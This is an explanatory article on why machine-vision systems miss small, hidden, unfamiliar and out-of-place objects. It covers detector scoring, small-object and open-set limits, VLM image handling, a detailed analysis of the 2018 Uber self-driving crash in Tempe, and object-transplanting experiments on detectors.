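# Why machine vision misses unexpected, hidden and small objects

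## How a machine reads a scene, and where it can go wrong

Computer vision extracts information from images, such as whether a photograph contains a dog, where the cars in a street are, or which number is on a speed sign. Driverless cars, security cameras and factory inspection lines depend on it. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, programs that engineers train on many examples instead of writing out rules. One kind, the object detector, draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class name and a confidence score. Another, the vision-language model (VLM), takes images and text together and answers in text. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models are VLMs.

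Both kinds perform well on ordinary photographs. They do much worse when an object is unfamiliar, stands in an odd place, covers few pixels or has no bearing on the user's question. They also struggle with occlusion, where one object hides part or all of another. Naming objects is only one part of scene understanding, which also includes knowing where they are, how they relate, what is hidden and what is likely to happen next. A program can correctly label every parked car in a picture without indicating that a child has just run behind one of them.

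### From pixels to boxes

A car's front camera takes a photograph 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. It shows a street with five bicycles. The nearest is large, the farthest is only 100 pixels across, and one is half hidden behind a parked van. A ladder that fell off a lorry lies in the lane ahead. The computer receives the photograph as a grid of 12 million pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue.

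YOLO26 is a typical detector. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the latest of the YOLO family, which the paper describes as the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry. YOLO26's standard input is 640 by 640 pixels, so the program first shrinks the photograph by a factor of 6.25 and pads the leftover strip. The farthest bicycle is now 16 pixels across. The network then computes features, which are lists of numbers that summarise what each neighbourhood of the image looks like. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to parts of objects and then to whole objects.

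The features sit on grids coarser than the pixels. YOLO26 uses three grids, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels across, which makes 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, or 8,400 in all. Each cell yields a candidate, which consists of four numbers that fix a box and one score for each class the detector can name. Most candidates are useless because they cover road or sky or repeat a neighbour's box. Older detectors keep the highest-scoring box and delete others that overlap it heavily. YOLO26 by default uses an output stage trained to produce one box per object, and it returns at most 300 boxes. The program then discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold, which Jocher and colleagues set at 0.25 in their illustrations. Any software that works from the list of boxes, such as a car's route planner, gets no record of the discarded ones.

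### Scoring a detector

To judge a detector's output, people draw the correct box round each real object by hand, and a program compares the detector's boxes with these. It measures how well two boxes match by intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The value is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (Padilla, Netto and da Silva, 2020) sets out the usual rules. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a hand-drawn box reaches a chosen minimum, often 0.5, and if several boxes match the same object, only one counts.

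Suppose the detector returns six boxes with the label "bicycle" for the street above. In order of confidence they might be:

| Confidence | What the box covers | Overlap | Correct at 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | nearest bicycle | 0.88 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | second bicycle | 0.81 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.75 | a folded pushchair | 0 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
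| 0.60 | third bicycle | 0.72 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | farthest bicycle, box out of place | 0.39 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.30 | bicycle behind the van | 0.56 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector finds. With the confidence threshold at 0.5, only the top four boxes remain, giving a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 adds the bicycle behind the van but also the misplaced box.

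Average precision (AP) sums up this trade-off in one number. It adds up the steps in recall, each multiplied by the best precision available at that recall or any higher one. Here the five steps of 0.2 get precisions of 1, 1, 0.75, 0.67 and, for the bicycle the detector never places properly, 0, which gives an AP of 0.68. AP depends heavily on how much a box must overlap an object to count as correct. At a minimum overlap of 0.3, the farthest bicycle counts as found and AP rises to 0.90. COCO, the standard benchmark for detectors, with more than 200,000 images and 80 object classes, averages AP over ten minimums from 0.50 to 0.95, which gives these six boxes only 0.40. So when a good detector scores 55 out of 100 on COCO, part of the shortfall comes from loosely fitting boxes and part from missed objects. The reported score, mean AP, is the average over all classes.

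The ladder doesn't count in this calculation because COCO has no class for ladders. Nobody draws a reference box around one, so when a detector misses it, its AP does not drop. A detector can therefore have a high AP and still miss every object outside COCO's classes.

### Why small objects are hard

In COCO, an object is small if it covers less area than a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and large if it covers more than a square of 96 by 96. About 41% of the objects in COCO are small, according to *Intrinsic Relationship Reasoning for Small Object Detection* (2020). *Scale-Aware Relay and Scale-Adaptive Loss for Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2025) uses "tiny" for objects under 16 by 16 pixels.

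After the image is shrunk, the farthest bicycle is 16 pixels across and fills one cell of the middle grid, whose cells are 16 pixels wide. If it lies across a cell boundary, it covers parts of two or four cells and shares them with the road. It covers a quarter of a cell on the coarsest grid and four cells on the finest. A bicycle 320 pixels across fills 400 cells of the middle grid. Each cell's numbers also depend on the surrounding pixels, which provide a little more information than the bicycle alone, but the network still has to distinguish the small bicycle from a litter bin or a shadow using one or a few cells.

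Small objects also leave less room for error in placing the box. Shifting a 16-pixel square box four pixels right and four down, as with the misplaced box in the table, reduces its overlap with the true box to 144/368, or 0.39. The same shift on the 320-pixel bicycle leaves an overlap of 0.95.

Training also puts small objects at a disadvantage. YOLO-type detectors learn to find an object from the grid cells whose centres fall inside its hand-drawn box. An object narrower than 8 pixels can fall between the centres of even the finest grid, and then it contributes nothing to training. To fix this, Jocher and colleagues treat any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when the program picks the cells. In their test, this raised AP on small objects slightly, from 29.0 to 29.6, but using 8 or 32 pixels instead of 16 lowered it below 29.0. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022),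 a survey, lists too few training samples among the causes, along with lost information, noisy features and low tolerance for a shifted box. That fits with the 41%, since a sample here is a match between an object and a cell, and small objects get few matches.

Over ten years, scores have risen for objects of every size, but the gap between small and large objects has not closed. RetinaNet, a strong detector of the late 2010s, scored 21.8 on COCO's small objects and 50.2 on its large ones in the figures Padilla and colleagues collected. *GTR* (2026), a paper on a fast new detector, reports 42.4 and 76.0 for the large version of its own model, and 41.3 and 72.7 for the largest YOLO26. The gap has grown from about 28 points to between 31 and 34, although scores for small objects have risen more in proportion.

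*GTR* also contains a fairly clean test of how much image resolution matters. Its small model scored 36.4 on small objects with images of 640 by 640 pixels and 42.4 with images of 1,280 by 1,280, while its score on large objects stayed at 70. Time per image roughly doubled, from 1.2 to 2.5 milliseconds. Higher resolution clearly helps, but small objects still trail large ones by more than 27 points, so resolution cannot be the whole explanation.

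### A fixed list of names

The ladder is a different problem. It is large, near and in plain view, but the detector has a closed set of classes, a fixed list of object kinds it learned to name in training. It must misname any other object, ignore it or call it unknown. Benchmarks hide this difficulty because their training and test images share the same categories, the closed-set assumption described in *Beyond Proposals* (2026). Real scenes also contain objects outside those categories. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) tested a detector with COCO's classes on a set of computer-generated rooms, where 100 of the 182 kinds of object were not on its list.

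Part of the trouble is the way many networks turn evidence into scores. The network gives each class a raw number, and a function called softmax converts these into shares that sum to one: the share of class *i* is e^(yᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(yⱼ) over all classes. Say a detector has three classes, and a real bicycle produces raw numbers of 6 for bicycle, 4 for car and 3 for person. Softmax gives bicycle 0.84. A ladder, which belongs to none of these classes, produces −2, −4 and −5, very weak evidence for all three. Softmax gives bicycle 0.84 again, because only the differences between the numbers matter, so the shares no longer show that nothing fitted. *Open Set Wireless Signal Classification* (2023), which addresses the same problem in radio signals, notes that shares summing to one make sense only if the classes cover every possibility.

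One remedy is to score each class separately, using the sigmoid function to map each raw number to a value between 0 and 1. The bicycle then gets 0.998 and the ladder 0.12, which a threshold would discard. Another is to add a "background" class for everything that is not a listed object. With either remedy, the best outcome is often that the detector doesn't report the ladder, which doesn't help a car about to drive over it. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) cites tests in which detectors with these remedies still confidently misnamed objects.

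Two lines of research try to detect objects that aren't on a detector's fixed list. An open-vocabulary detector takes a text prompt along with the image and looks for whatever the prompt names, so it can look for a ladder if someone thinks to type "ladder". An open-world detector gets no prompt and has to draw boxes around unlisted objects and label them unknown. This is still hard. The detector that Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *NEST* outperforms its rivals but finds only 29.8% to 43.5% of unknown objects, depending on the test.

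### From pixels to an answer in words

A VLM has no fixed list, so it can in principle name the ladder. Suppose a user sends it the same photograph with the question "Is it safe to drive on?" The service hosting the model first fits the image to its own limits, and *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) found that the rules differ across four vendors. The service for recent Claude models shrinks a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 2,212 by 1,659. Gemini's default setting turns it into 1,064 visual tokens. OpenAI's default, for the two models tested, keeps it at full size but rejects much larger images.

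A VLM cuts an image into visual tokens, which are usually square patches of pixels. Claude's patches are 28 pixels wide, so the farthest bicycle is about two tokens wide and two tokens tall. The network turns the visual tokens and the words of the question into lists of numbers, processes them together, and generates its answer one piece of text at a time.

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, trace this pipeline's misses both to objects that get too few tokens and to calls that require the model to search and report too much at once. A detector's user can lower the threshold to see more candidates, but a VLM's user gets a paragraph with no list of candidates behind it. If the paragraph leaves out the ladder, the user can't tell from it whether the ladder had too few pixels, the model misread them, or the model had the information but wrote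 about the traffic lights instead. Asking for a confidence figure helps only somewhat. Vohra and Xu treat it as a number the model states, not as a calibrated probability.

### Distance, speed and time

A single photograph also doesn't record distance, which has to be inferred. It does record colour and lettering, which no other common car sensor records well. Networks can now estimate depth from one camera image fairly well, but when *GTR* builds a three-dimensional street from night-time pictures, it still takes the scale of each frame from lidar.

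Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. An echo from 100 metres away returns after about two thirds of a microsecond. The sensor produces a cloud of points with known positions, and it does not depend on daylight. The points spread out with distance. Beams 0.2 degrees apart land about 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so they can miss a thin pole or a hanging chain. Heavy rain, fog and dust also scatter the light.

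Radar does the same with radio waves, which get through fog and rain far better. It also directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, using the shift in the echo's frequency. But it measures direction poorly, so it has trouble separating neighbouring objects. Because signs, kerbs and parked cars all send back echoes, some driving systems give little weight to echoes from stationary objects. Carmakers combine sensors so that one can make up for another's weaknesses, but a van blocks both the laser and the camera, and radar only occasionally gets a signal underneath or around it.

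Tracking links detections of one object over time so that the system can estimate its speed and path. If a bicycle moves half a metre between frames taken a tenth of a second apart, it is travelling at five metres per second. The tracker predicts where each object will appear in the next frame, matches new detections to these predictions by closeness or overlap, and updates each object's speed and direction. When an object disappears, the tracker usually keeps predicting its position for a short while in case it is only hidden, and then deletes it. A longer wait makes the tracker less likely to lose a cyclist behind a van, but more likely to keep objects that have left the road. If the tracker fails to match an object to its earlier detections, it treats the object as new and has no history from which to estimate its speed.

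### Five steps

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025), a survey of driving datasets, sorts vision tasks by whether they feed into perception, prediction, decision support or planning. Dividing perception more finely helps trace a particular failure, so the table splits it into five steps, with the same street as the example.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
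|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Enough light, laser or radio signal from the object reaches the program | The van hides a bicycle, or shrinking leaves it a few pixels wide |
| Recognising | The program separates the object from the background and names it, or marks it unknown | The ladder gets no box, or gets the name "bicycle" |
| Tracking | The program follows the object from frame to frame | A cyclist emerges from behind the van as a new object with no speed |
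| Relating to context | The program connects the object with its surroundings | The output contains "ladder" but not that it lies across the car's own lane |
| Acting | The car brakes or steers, or the VLM gives an answer that fits | The planner has the ladder's position and the car drives on |

Context means everything in an image other than the object in question. A program can use it as evidence, for example by treating a blurred shape on a cycle path as more likely to be a bicycle. But this can make the program less likely to recognize an object in an unusual place. Context also determines whether an object matters, so naming the object correctly is not enough. Huang and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree, which belongs to a familiar class, vegetation, but is dangerous because it lies across the road. They add the example of ordinary things that are critical at a given moment,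 such as a traffic light turning yellow.

These steps concern unaltered scenes. A separate field studies adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered to make a model misread them.

Finding the step at fault is harder than the table suggests, because different failures can produce the same output. Zhang and colleagues traced what happened to unknown objects inside the detector they had started from. For 61% of these objects, the detector drew a good box and labelled it "unknown", but then dropped the box in the final selection because patches of background had scored higher. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the detector had found nothing there.

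## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with a bicycle whom the car kept reclassifying

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators could trace which steps failed because the car logged what its software detected, how it labelled each object and where it predicted the object would go. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the log from Uber and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

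The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an automated driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing. A lidar on the roof had a range of more than 100 metres in every direction, eight radars reached up to 180 metres, and eleven cameras covered the surroundings. The system drove only on routes that Uber had already mapped, in this case an 11.2-mile loop that its test cars had driven about 50,000 times. One operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

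The road was dry, the streetlights were on, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, just under the 45 mph limit. Herzberg walked from the median on the car's left towards the right side of the road, at a point with no crosswalk.

### What the car recorded

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres (350 feet) ahead, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system recorded no sensor failure. Unlike the car in the 2023 San Francisco crash, which lost a person from view, it had an object at her position from then until the crash, but it kept changing the object's label.

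| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stays where it is after each switch; travels along the left lane whenever the label holds |
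| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Travels in the car's own lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Unchanged; an alarm sounds |

The software used the label "other" for objects it had detected but could not identify. It also had a "pedestrian" label but never applied it to Herzberg.

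The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed by about 5 mph, mostly for a right turn planned at the next junction. The system planned a further slowdown in the last fifth of a second before impact, but it is unclear from the log whether this had begun before the operator grabbed the wheel.

A wrong forecast can do great harm even when the position is correct. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and expected it to stay still, so it planned to steer past on the right. But Herzberg was walking to the right, towards the planned path. Three tenths of a second later the plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency.

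The cameras contributed little. In the forward camera's video Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, shoes first. She was wearing a dark coat, and the bicycle had no side reflectors. Lidar scans, which don't depend on daylight, had shown her more than three seconds earlier. The NTSB doesn't say which features of the scans led to each label.

### How a label became a forecast

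Uber's software predicted an object's path from a goal, which depended on the object's label, and a tracking history, which recorded where the object had already been. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would move along that lane with the traffic. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, describes how the goal and the tracking history could fail together.

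The first weakness was that the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's label. Suppose a person crosses a road at 1.4 metres per second while a lidar measures her position ten times a second. After one second, the software has eleven positions from which to calculate her speed and direction. If it then changes her label, it has only one position, which isn't enough to calculate either, so it forecasts that she will stay put. In the log, this happens at 5.2 seconds before impact, at 4.2, several times between 3.8 and 2.7, and again at 2.6. Radar's speed reading was little help because Herzberg was moving across the car's path.

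The treatment of "other" objects made this worse. The software gave them no goal, since an object of unknown kind has no typical direction of travel. It treated each one as static and ignored it as a possible obstacle unless it was already in the car's path. That's a reasonable guess for most unnamed things near a road, such as bins and bushes, but "other" also covers anything the software fails to recognise, and a moving person is the worst case. The software therefore made its most confident forecast, that the object would not move, when it should have been most uncertain. Benchmarks for unknown objects credit a program for marking an unfamiliar thing as unknown, and by that standard Uber's software was right at 5.2 seconds.

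A correct label alone would not have been enough either. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it assigned no goal to a pedestrian there. It could still forecast a crossing from the pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" from one moment to the next. A stable correct label would therefore probably have been enough. When the label was new, only an assumed goal of crossing might have helped, and the crosswalk rule prevented the software from assigning one.

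The lost history does not seem to explain the whole error. According to the log, the label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough to build up a short history, yet the system still forecast that the bicycle would ride along the left-hand lane. Any sideways movement in that history did not override the assumption that bicycles follow lanes. The NTSB attributes the wrong forecast to the combination of a wrong label, discarded history and the system's failure to consider that someone might cross outside a crosswalk.

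Of the five steps, sensing worked but recognition and tracking failed. The crosswalk rule is a failure to relate the object to its surroundings, because the designers had built in an assumption about where people walk that was false on this road. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered this. A one-day count in June 2018 found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on the 500-foot stretch around the crash site, which has no sidewalk, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. The median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path, beside signs prohibiting crossing.

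### Labels that change are common

Other driving systems also switch labels while tracking an object. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) examined the Lyft Level 5 dataset, 1,118 hours of recordings from self-driving test cars in Palo Alto. The most likely label changed during observation for 2.1% of road users and objects. Most switches were to or from "unknown", as in Tempe, but 14,500 objects had labels that switched between two known classes. In one scene, the system relabelled a pedestrian as a "car" while the person stood right beside the test car, waiting to cross, so distance alone doesn't explain the errors.

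Ivanovic and colleagues tried smoothing the labels by taking a majority vote over the last half second, but this corrected only 1 to 3% of the switches because the wrong labels lasted too long. A vote over a longer period would catch more of them but would also delay the correct label, and a car at 44 mph travels about ten metres in half a second.

Ivanovic and colleagues give the forecasting program the probability of every class at every time step, along with the object's position, speed and acceleration. Most forecasting programs receive only the most likely class, even though the recognition program has computed a probability for each. Suppose a person with a bicycle is rated 0.45 bicycle, 0.35 vehicle and 0.20 pedestrian. A forecaster that receives only "bicycle" will predict that the object moves along the lane. Ivanovic and colleagues also use one simple model of motion for every object,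 because the physical limits of a car, which can't move sideways, would wrongly constrain a pedestrian. A small change in the probabilities then changes the forecast only slightly, and the program keeps the object's history. In their tests, this improved forecasts for objects with uncertain labels without reducing overall accuracy.

Using probabilities for several labels instead of a single label helps only if the probabilities reflect real uncertainty. In the Lyft data they were nearly always close to 0 or 1, even for objects whose label later changed, so Ivanovic and colleagues expected their method to do about as well there as one that gets a single label. They collected a second dataset in Tokyo to get more realistic uncertainty. The NTSB gives no probabilities for the labels in the Tempe log, so it's unclear whether Uber's software rated a pedestrian almost as likely as the label it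 chose or very unlikely.

More recent work also supports remembering how an object was classified earlier. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) tested a roadside lidar system that labels objects largely by size. In this small test, the system labelled 47 of 48 tracks correctly. The exception was a cyclist riding straight at the sensor, whom it labelled a pedestrian because the two are about equally wide from the front. The paper proposes keeping the most probable class over the whole track, the reverse of Uber's rule.

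A car can also lose part of an object's history without relabelling the object. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) studied Apollo and Autoware, two widely used driving systems. If lidar scans arrive ten times a second, the system drops any scan that takes longer than 100 milliseconds to process, and scans with more objects take longer. They altered recorded scans so that the detectors would find more objects. Average processing time rose by up to 11.5 milliseconds, the share of dropped scans went up by 9%, and forecasts of other road users' paths deviated significantly. The results show that forecasts still depend heavily on an unbroken record of where an object has been, but because these were deliberate stress tests, they don't measure how often scans are dropped on the road.

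### One second without braking

The software did not forecast a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then took no action for one second because Uber had designed it to delay its response.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking beyond set limits. These were 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) for deceleration, about 0.71 of the acceleration due to gravity, and 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³) for jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. The jerk limit governs how quickly the brakes can come on. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator had a chance to take over during that second but got no alert when it began.

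If the danger remained after that, the car braked up to the limits when doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because of false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that doesn't exist and the car makes an extreme manoeuvre. This is the trade-off between precision and recall again, but here a false alarm can make the car brake hard and endanger the driver behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't attribute these collisions to needless braking, but they make Uber's concern about it understandable.

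The delay was one way to limit false alarms, but the faster the car was going, the farther it travelled during the delay. At 44 mph, a car covers almost 20 metres in a second. The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a planned action can be reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining that delay with a design that would not brake just to make a crash less severe, when there were few other safeguards.

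Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as a backup, but Uber had it switched off whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. With its system on, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, braking from about 1.4 seconds before impact. The car did not need to stop to miss her, since slowing down gave her time to get past. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have avoided fewer collisions. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also re-enacted the crash with a standard XC90 and a motorised dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

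### Room to stop

We can calculate from Uber's braking limits how late a correct forecast could have come and still saved Herzberg, assuming the car was travelling at 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) and braked as hard as those limits allowed.

The car's deceleration builds at 5 m/s³, so it takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². In that time the car slows by ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 metres per second, to 14.8 metres per second, and travels 19.7 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 = 25.3 metres.

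From there it brakes steadily at 7 m/s². Stopping from 14.8 metres per second takes another 14.8² ÷ (2 × 7) = 15.6 metres, for a total of about 41 metres. A one-second delay before braking begins adds 19.7 metres, bringing the total to about 61.

The NTSB puts the car about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. It covered about 26 metres in the next 1.3 seconds, so it was about 48 metres away when the label first became "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 21 metres away.

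| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Needed to stop | Needed with a one-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 74 m | 41 m | 61 m |
| 2.6 | 48 m | 41 m | 61 m |
| 1.2 | 21 m | 40 m | 59 m |

With a correct forecast 3.9 seconds before impact, the car would have stopped well short of her even after the delay. With a correct forecast at 2.6 seconds, it would have stopped about 7 metres short of her, but would have hit her if the delay had applied. It probably wouldn't have applied, because Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking beyond the limits, and the braking needed here was just within them. Without a delay, the car could still have stopped in time until about 2.2 seconds before impact, so a correct forecast would have been enough for more than three seconds after the first detection.

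These figures are approximate, but not by enough to change the comparison. The car was doing 44.8 mph at 3.9 seconds, which adds about a metre to the stopping distance. The calculation assumes that the brakes respond at once. The log's times are rounded to a tenth of a second, in which the car travelled two metres, and working backwards from the moment of impact gives about 50 metres at 2.6 seconds instead of 48. The calculation also requires a full stop, but a slower car might have missed Herzberg because she was walking out of its way.

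At 1.2 seconds before impact, no braking within Uber's limits could have prevented the collision. Immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 36, because the jerk limit made the brakes come on slowly. If they had come on four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the same calculation gives about 25 mph. By that stage, the slow onset of braking therefore mattered as much as the one-second delay.

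### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause, and said her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Streaming service records showed that her account was playing a television programme the whole time. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it, covering nearly the whole period when the software was switching labels.

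An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. Four days later, in the same light, a police officer drove the car slowly towards a colleague standing at the edge of the lanes in dark clothes with a bicycle, and could see the colleague from 637 feet away. A person could see more than the dark video from the car's cameras suggests. The investigators concluded that a driver watching the road would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

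Emphasizing the operator's role is reasonable because everyone involved knew that the software was unfinished and would make mistakes, and the operator was there to catch them. On this reading, a wrong label is an ordinary event in testing, and the pedestrian died because no one corrected it.

But Uber had designed that safeguard badly, and the NTSB attributed the company's contributing failures to its inadequate safety culture. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it fails less often. In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. The reviews it did between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving group had a technical team for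 system safety but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to the trade publication ISHN. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

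Prosecutors charged the operator but declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television programme played on another phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that with one person in the car a crash was "not a question of if but when". *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in the operator's seat to respond instantly.

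The car's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, less time than a person needs to move a foot to the brake. An operator who relied on the alert could not have braked in time, so the arrangement worked only if she noticed the danger unaided. Her distraction explains why nobody corrected the software's error, but not why the software made it. The log had recorded the error for more than four seconds before she looked up.

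### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed each of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk was trying to cross the road. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. After moving its own radars to another frequency, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on. According to the NTSB, Uber had planned some of these changes before the crash, but the NTSB does not say which ones.

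The NTSB doesn't mention a new goal for "other" objects. Keeping the history should still fix much of that problem, because the program can then use an unidentified object's past positions to detect that it is moving.

Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. In August 2020 the company promised to publish more about the safety of its self-driving cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

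Uber tested its September 2018 software by replaying the sensor data from the crash. The software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, forecast that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The test shows that the sensor data contained enough information to recognise her. But it was the company's own simulation of a single case that its engineers had studied closely, so it can't show how the software would handle other unusual objects.

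Uber also reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but that was at 25 mph. A car with the new limits needs about 11 metres to stop from that speed and about 31 metres from 44 mph. The slower car can wait until an object is closer and its sensors have a better view before deciding, so the result is weak evidence about whether Uber could have dropped the delay at the speed at which the car hit Herzberg.

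## An elephant in the living room: objects where they do not belong

Uber's engineers wrote the crosswalk rule into their software, but a neural network can learn such assumptions from its training photographs, which show elephants on grassland and keyboards on desks. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested what happens when objects appear in unexpected places. They cut objects out of some photographs and pasted them into others, a method they called object transplanting.

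### Moving an elephant around a room

The photographs came from COCO, which supplies an outline for every labeled object. For each test, a program picked two photographs at random, cut one object out of the first along its outline and pasted it into the second, leaving all other pixels unchanged. It then moved the object across the picture ten pixels at a time, which gave about a thousand versions of a typical photograph. The researchers excluded objects too large to move around and objects too small to identify without their surroundings. They ran object detectors on the versions and compared the boxes with those from the unaltered photograph.

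The five detectors tested scored between 21 and 43 in mean AP on COCO. Unlike the ladder, the elephant was one of the 80 COCO classes that all five had learned, so the problem was not a missing name. The elephant was also large, sharp and unobstructed, so sensing was not the problem either.

The strongest of the five detectors produced the paper's best-known failure. In the original image of a man playing a video game in a living room, it detected the person, the furniture, a cup and some books. When an elephant was added, the results depended on the elephant's position. The detector missed the elephant in five of the eleven positions shown in the paper and labeled it a chair in another. It also sometimes labeled the elephant a sheep, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*. With the elephant present, the detector also missed the cup and the books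 and labeled a chair as a couch. Some of the affected objects did not touch the elephant.

Labels changed even when the researchers copied an object to another place in the same photograph, which added no new kind of object to the scene. The detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote", and the partly covered base of a plant close to a person's hand as a handbag or a cup. People keep remotes near televisions and hold handbags and cups, which suggests that the detector was using the surroundings to identify unclear shapes.

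### How often the other boxes changed

The printed examples were chosen from those with the most newly reported classes, so they don't show how common the failures are. To measure that, the researchers pasted an object into 29 photographs at positions five pixels apart and scored how much the boxes around the original objects changed. The score is the average overlap between each original box and the new box of the same class paired with it, so the pasted object's own box does not lower it.

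Suppose a detector finds four objects in a room, including a cup. If all four boxes stay where they were, the score is 1. If one box shifts and overlaps its old position by 0.9, the score is 3.9/4, or 0.975. If the cup's box disappears, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. A position counts as affected when the score falls below a threshold, and the researchers tried five thresholds.

| Share of positions affected (%) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
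|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All positions, ignoring class names | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
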